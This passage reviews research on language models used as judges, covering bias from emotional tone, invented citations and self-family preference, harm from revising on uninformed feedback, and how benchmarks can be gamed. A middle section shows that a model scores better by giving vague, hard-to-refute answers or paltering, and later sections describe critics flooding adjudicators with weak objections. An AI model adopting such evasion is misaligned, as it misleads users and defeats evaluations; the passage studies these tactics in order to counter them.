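Emotional tone still sways judges, and the 2026 judges were no better at ignoring it than those from 2024. When Lukassen and colleagues used versions of the better answer rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or afraid, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, which would justify some of the changed verdicts. Invented citations tended to count against an answer. Decision models' accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. If a test had added citations only to the worse answers, this reaction would have looked like good judgement. The reaction may be partly justified, since some of the citations were implausible, but only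 a test with real sources could settle that.

A strong model family deserves more wins, so a judge's preference for its own family can reflect quality as well as bias. To separate the two, Awuni and colleagues compared different judges' support for the same family's answers. Qwen's answers got 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three judges. Yi's answers got 49.7% from the Yi judge and an average of 42.1% from the others. Both gaps are 7.6 points, but comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would have made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi almost neutral. Across the four families, the advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. The judges could predict their own family's text more easily, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

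Judges of the German law exams had a full reference solution. Zubaer and colleagues estimated that a model still gained 1.6 to 2.7 points out of 100 when it was on the judging panel, and at most 0.62 points when a judge was another model from the same company. Correcting for this didn't change the ranking, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was on the panel, saw its lead over the next model shrink from 2.3 points to 0.2.

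### Revising answers on a judge's feedback

Many systems let a judge criticise an answer and then have the model revise it. Kumar and colleagues tested this when the judge can't see all the requirements the answer must meet. Their main test used 1,080 responses to prompts with 1,664 instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. One group of responses got feedback from a judge that saw only the response. For comparison, they told the model to revise without any feedback.

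They repeated the experiment with factual questions, where the judge did not have the source, and with school mathematics, where it did not have the problem. A program scored every result.

| | Instructions met | Factual questions right | Mathematics problems right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Feedback from a judge without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Feedback from a judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
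| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Told what a program found wrong | 90% | 81% | 91% |

Feedback from a judge that wasn't shown the instructions helped the model fix 90 of the instructions it had missed, but led it to break 331 that it had already met. When told only to revise, the model fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331, and the model broke the other 146 while changing something else. On 300 of the responses, three rounds of the judge's feedback lowered the share of instructions met from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

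A judge that sees only the response is an extreme case. In a more realistic follow-up, the judge saw the user's request but not the instructions on format and wording, as if a company had put those in a hidden prompt. The share of instructions met still fell by 8 points. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a second judge, also made results worse without the material but improved them on all three tasks when it had it.

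The mathematics column shows that revision can make answers worse even without bad advice. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can check its work against an instruction by rereading it, but has nothing new to consult once it has finished a calculation, so it takes a request to revise mainly as a sign that something must be wrong. In all of these experiments, the model was acting on false complaints rather than trying to fool the judge, and doing so can make an answer worse even if it looks better to the judge.

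### Answers with nothing to refute

A model can escape refutation by claiming very little. In Popper's terms, such an answer passes the test because it could hardly have failed. For example, "Some experts believe that coffee might help certain people's memory" is almost impossible to disprove, and a reader learns almost nothing from it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) lists related habits, including empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers and "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements that leave out context.

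Suppose critics refute 60% of definite wrong answers and 5% of definite right ones. If a model has a 40% chance of being right, a definite answer survives 62% of the time (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.4). If a vague answer survives 95% of the time, the model does better by being vague. Definite answers do better once adjudicators reject more than 38% of vague ones, so a rule against vague answers can work without catching all of them. Critique-Resilient Benchmarking has such a rule for answers too obscure to check.

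Failing every answer that contains a hedge would be a poor rule. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so the rule would miss about three quarters of the wrong answers and fail some right ones. It would also teach models to hide their doubts, which they already express too rarely. Some of the questions left out information needed to answer them, and models mentioned the gap or stated an assumption in only 5.7% of their attempted answers to those questions.

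A better rule separates uncertain answers from non-answers. The grading instructions in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) put "I don't know" in a separate category from correct and incorrect answers, but grade any attempt, even a guess, as an ordinary answer. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) includes a guideline that hedging doesn't excuse a factual error. The score for abstaining also matters. If a right answer gains one point, a wrong one loses k points and abstaining scores zero, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds k/(1 + k), which is 50% for k = 1 and 75% for k = 3.

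The grader in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* first records whether the answer states a definite conclusion. It also reduces most of the score to a quarter of its value for a serious error, even if the answer matches the reference. An answer that correctly says the product of two irrational numbers can be rational, but adds that every whole number has an irrational square root, would score between 0.225 and 0.325 out of 1 if the judge detected the error and rated it serious.

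When a task has many acceptable answers, test makers can require particular content. *Judge Like Human Examiners* (2026) splits a reference answer into points weighted by importance, so a short, safe answer loses marks for what it omits. In the German law essays, on average, 56% of the legal provisions that models cited also appeared in the reference solution, but models cited only 14.5 provisions per essay, compared with 52 in the solution. A critic who checked only the models' citations would have missed the omissions, which were most of the problem. But requiring particular content brings back the weakness of relying on a single reference answer.

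Test makers can also require claims that people can check. A prompt in *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) counts a claim as verifiable only if it avoids vague terms and makes clear what it refers to. This shouldn't force the model to take a side on a contested task. If parents ask whether to read a fifteen-year-old's messages, the model can state what the decision depends on, such as evidence of contact with a dangerous adult, so that people can examine it. Saying only "it depends" wouldn't help the parents decide.

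These rules need their own control answers. Testers could make known wrong answers vague and see how many survive, then check how many honest answers that express justified doubt survive. Without both tests, they can't tell whether a rule has reduced evasion or only changed how models phrase things.

### Too many objections and persuasive replies

Critics can also exploit the rules by raising so many weak objections that the adjudicator eventually accepts one. If an adjudicator wrongly upholds 5% of unfounded objections, independently of one another, a critic who raises 20 of them defeats a correct answer 64% of the time. Limiting the critic to three objections lowers this to 14%. But the limit helps little if the adjudicator often upholds unfounded objections. When judging objections to definitions, Claude Opus 4.5 upheld 47% of those that people had rejected, and at that rate three unfounded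 objections would succeed 85% of the time. Deducting a point for each rejected objection and awarding one for each upheld objection would barely deter the critic either, since it would lose an average of only 0.06 points per unfounded objection.

Kumar and colleagues' experiments give some evidence on limiting a judge's complaints, although the complaints went to a model revising its answer, not to an adjudicator. Acting only on the most serious complaint from a judge that had not seen the instructions reduced the harm from a loss of 10.1 points to one of 3.8. In a separate test on answers drawn from source texts, requiring a judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint reduced false complaints only modestly, from 3.36 to 2.88 per correct answer. Asking the judge whether a response met every instruction, instead of whether it was good, lowered the share of satisfied instructions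 that it wrongly criticised from 55% to 41%, but the revised responses were no better overall. Acting only on complaints shared by two versions of the judge also did no better than just telling the model to revise.

When the answering model replies to a critic, a fluent defence may persuade an adjudicator to overlook a real error. Direct measurements of this are scarce, and the related evidence is mixed. Lukassen and colleagues tested judges on answers whose reasoning had become nonsense while the conclusion stayed correct. The typical decision model's probability for such an answer fell by 83 percentage points, but the nonsense was blatant, with unicorns and dragon scales in a sum about the price of a pen, and a skilled defence would be harder to see through.

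Appeals to popular opinion swayed some decision models. A sentence claiming that most people preferred the worse answer changed 26% and 27% of verdicts for two decision models built on Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 6% for Qwen3.8-27B itself. An adjudicator with that weakness could accept a reply that cites a consensus and ignores the objection.

Test makers can reduce the risk by having the adjudicator check the witness before reading any defence. If a critic offers 9 as an odd number above 1 that isn't prime, the adjudicator can confirm that 9 is 3 × 3, whatever the reply says. Test makers could also leave out the exchange of replies, which brought no measurable benefit in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. But then whoever gave a correct answer couldn't explain why an objection fails, which matters most on contested tasks, where the objection often depends on what a word means.
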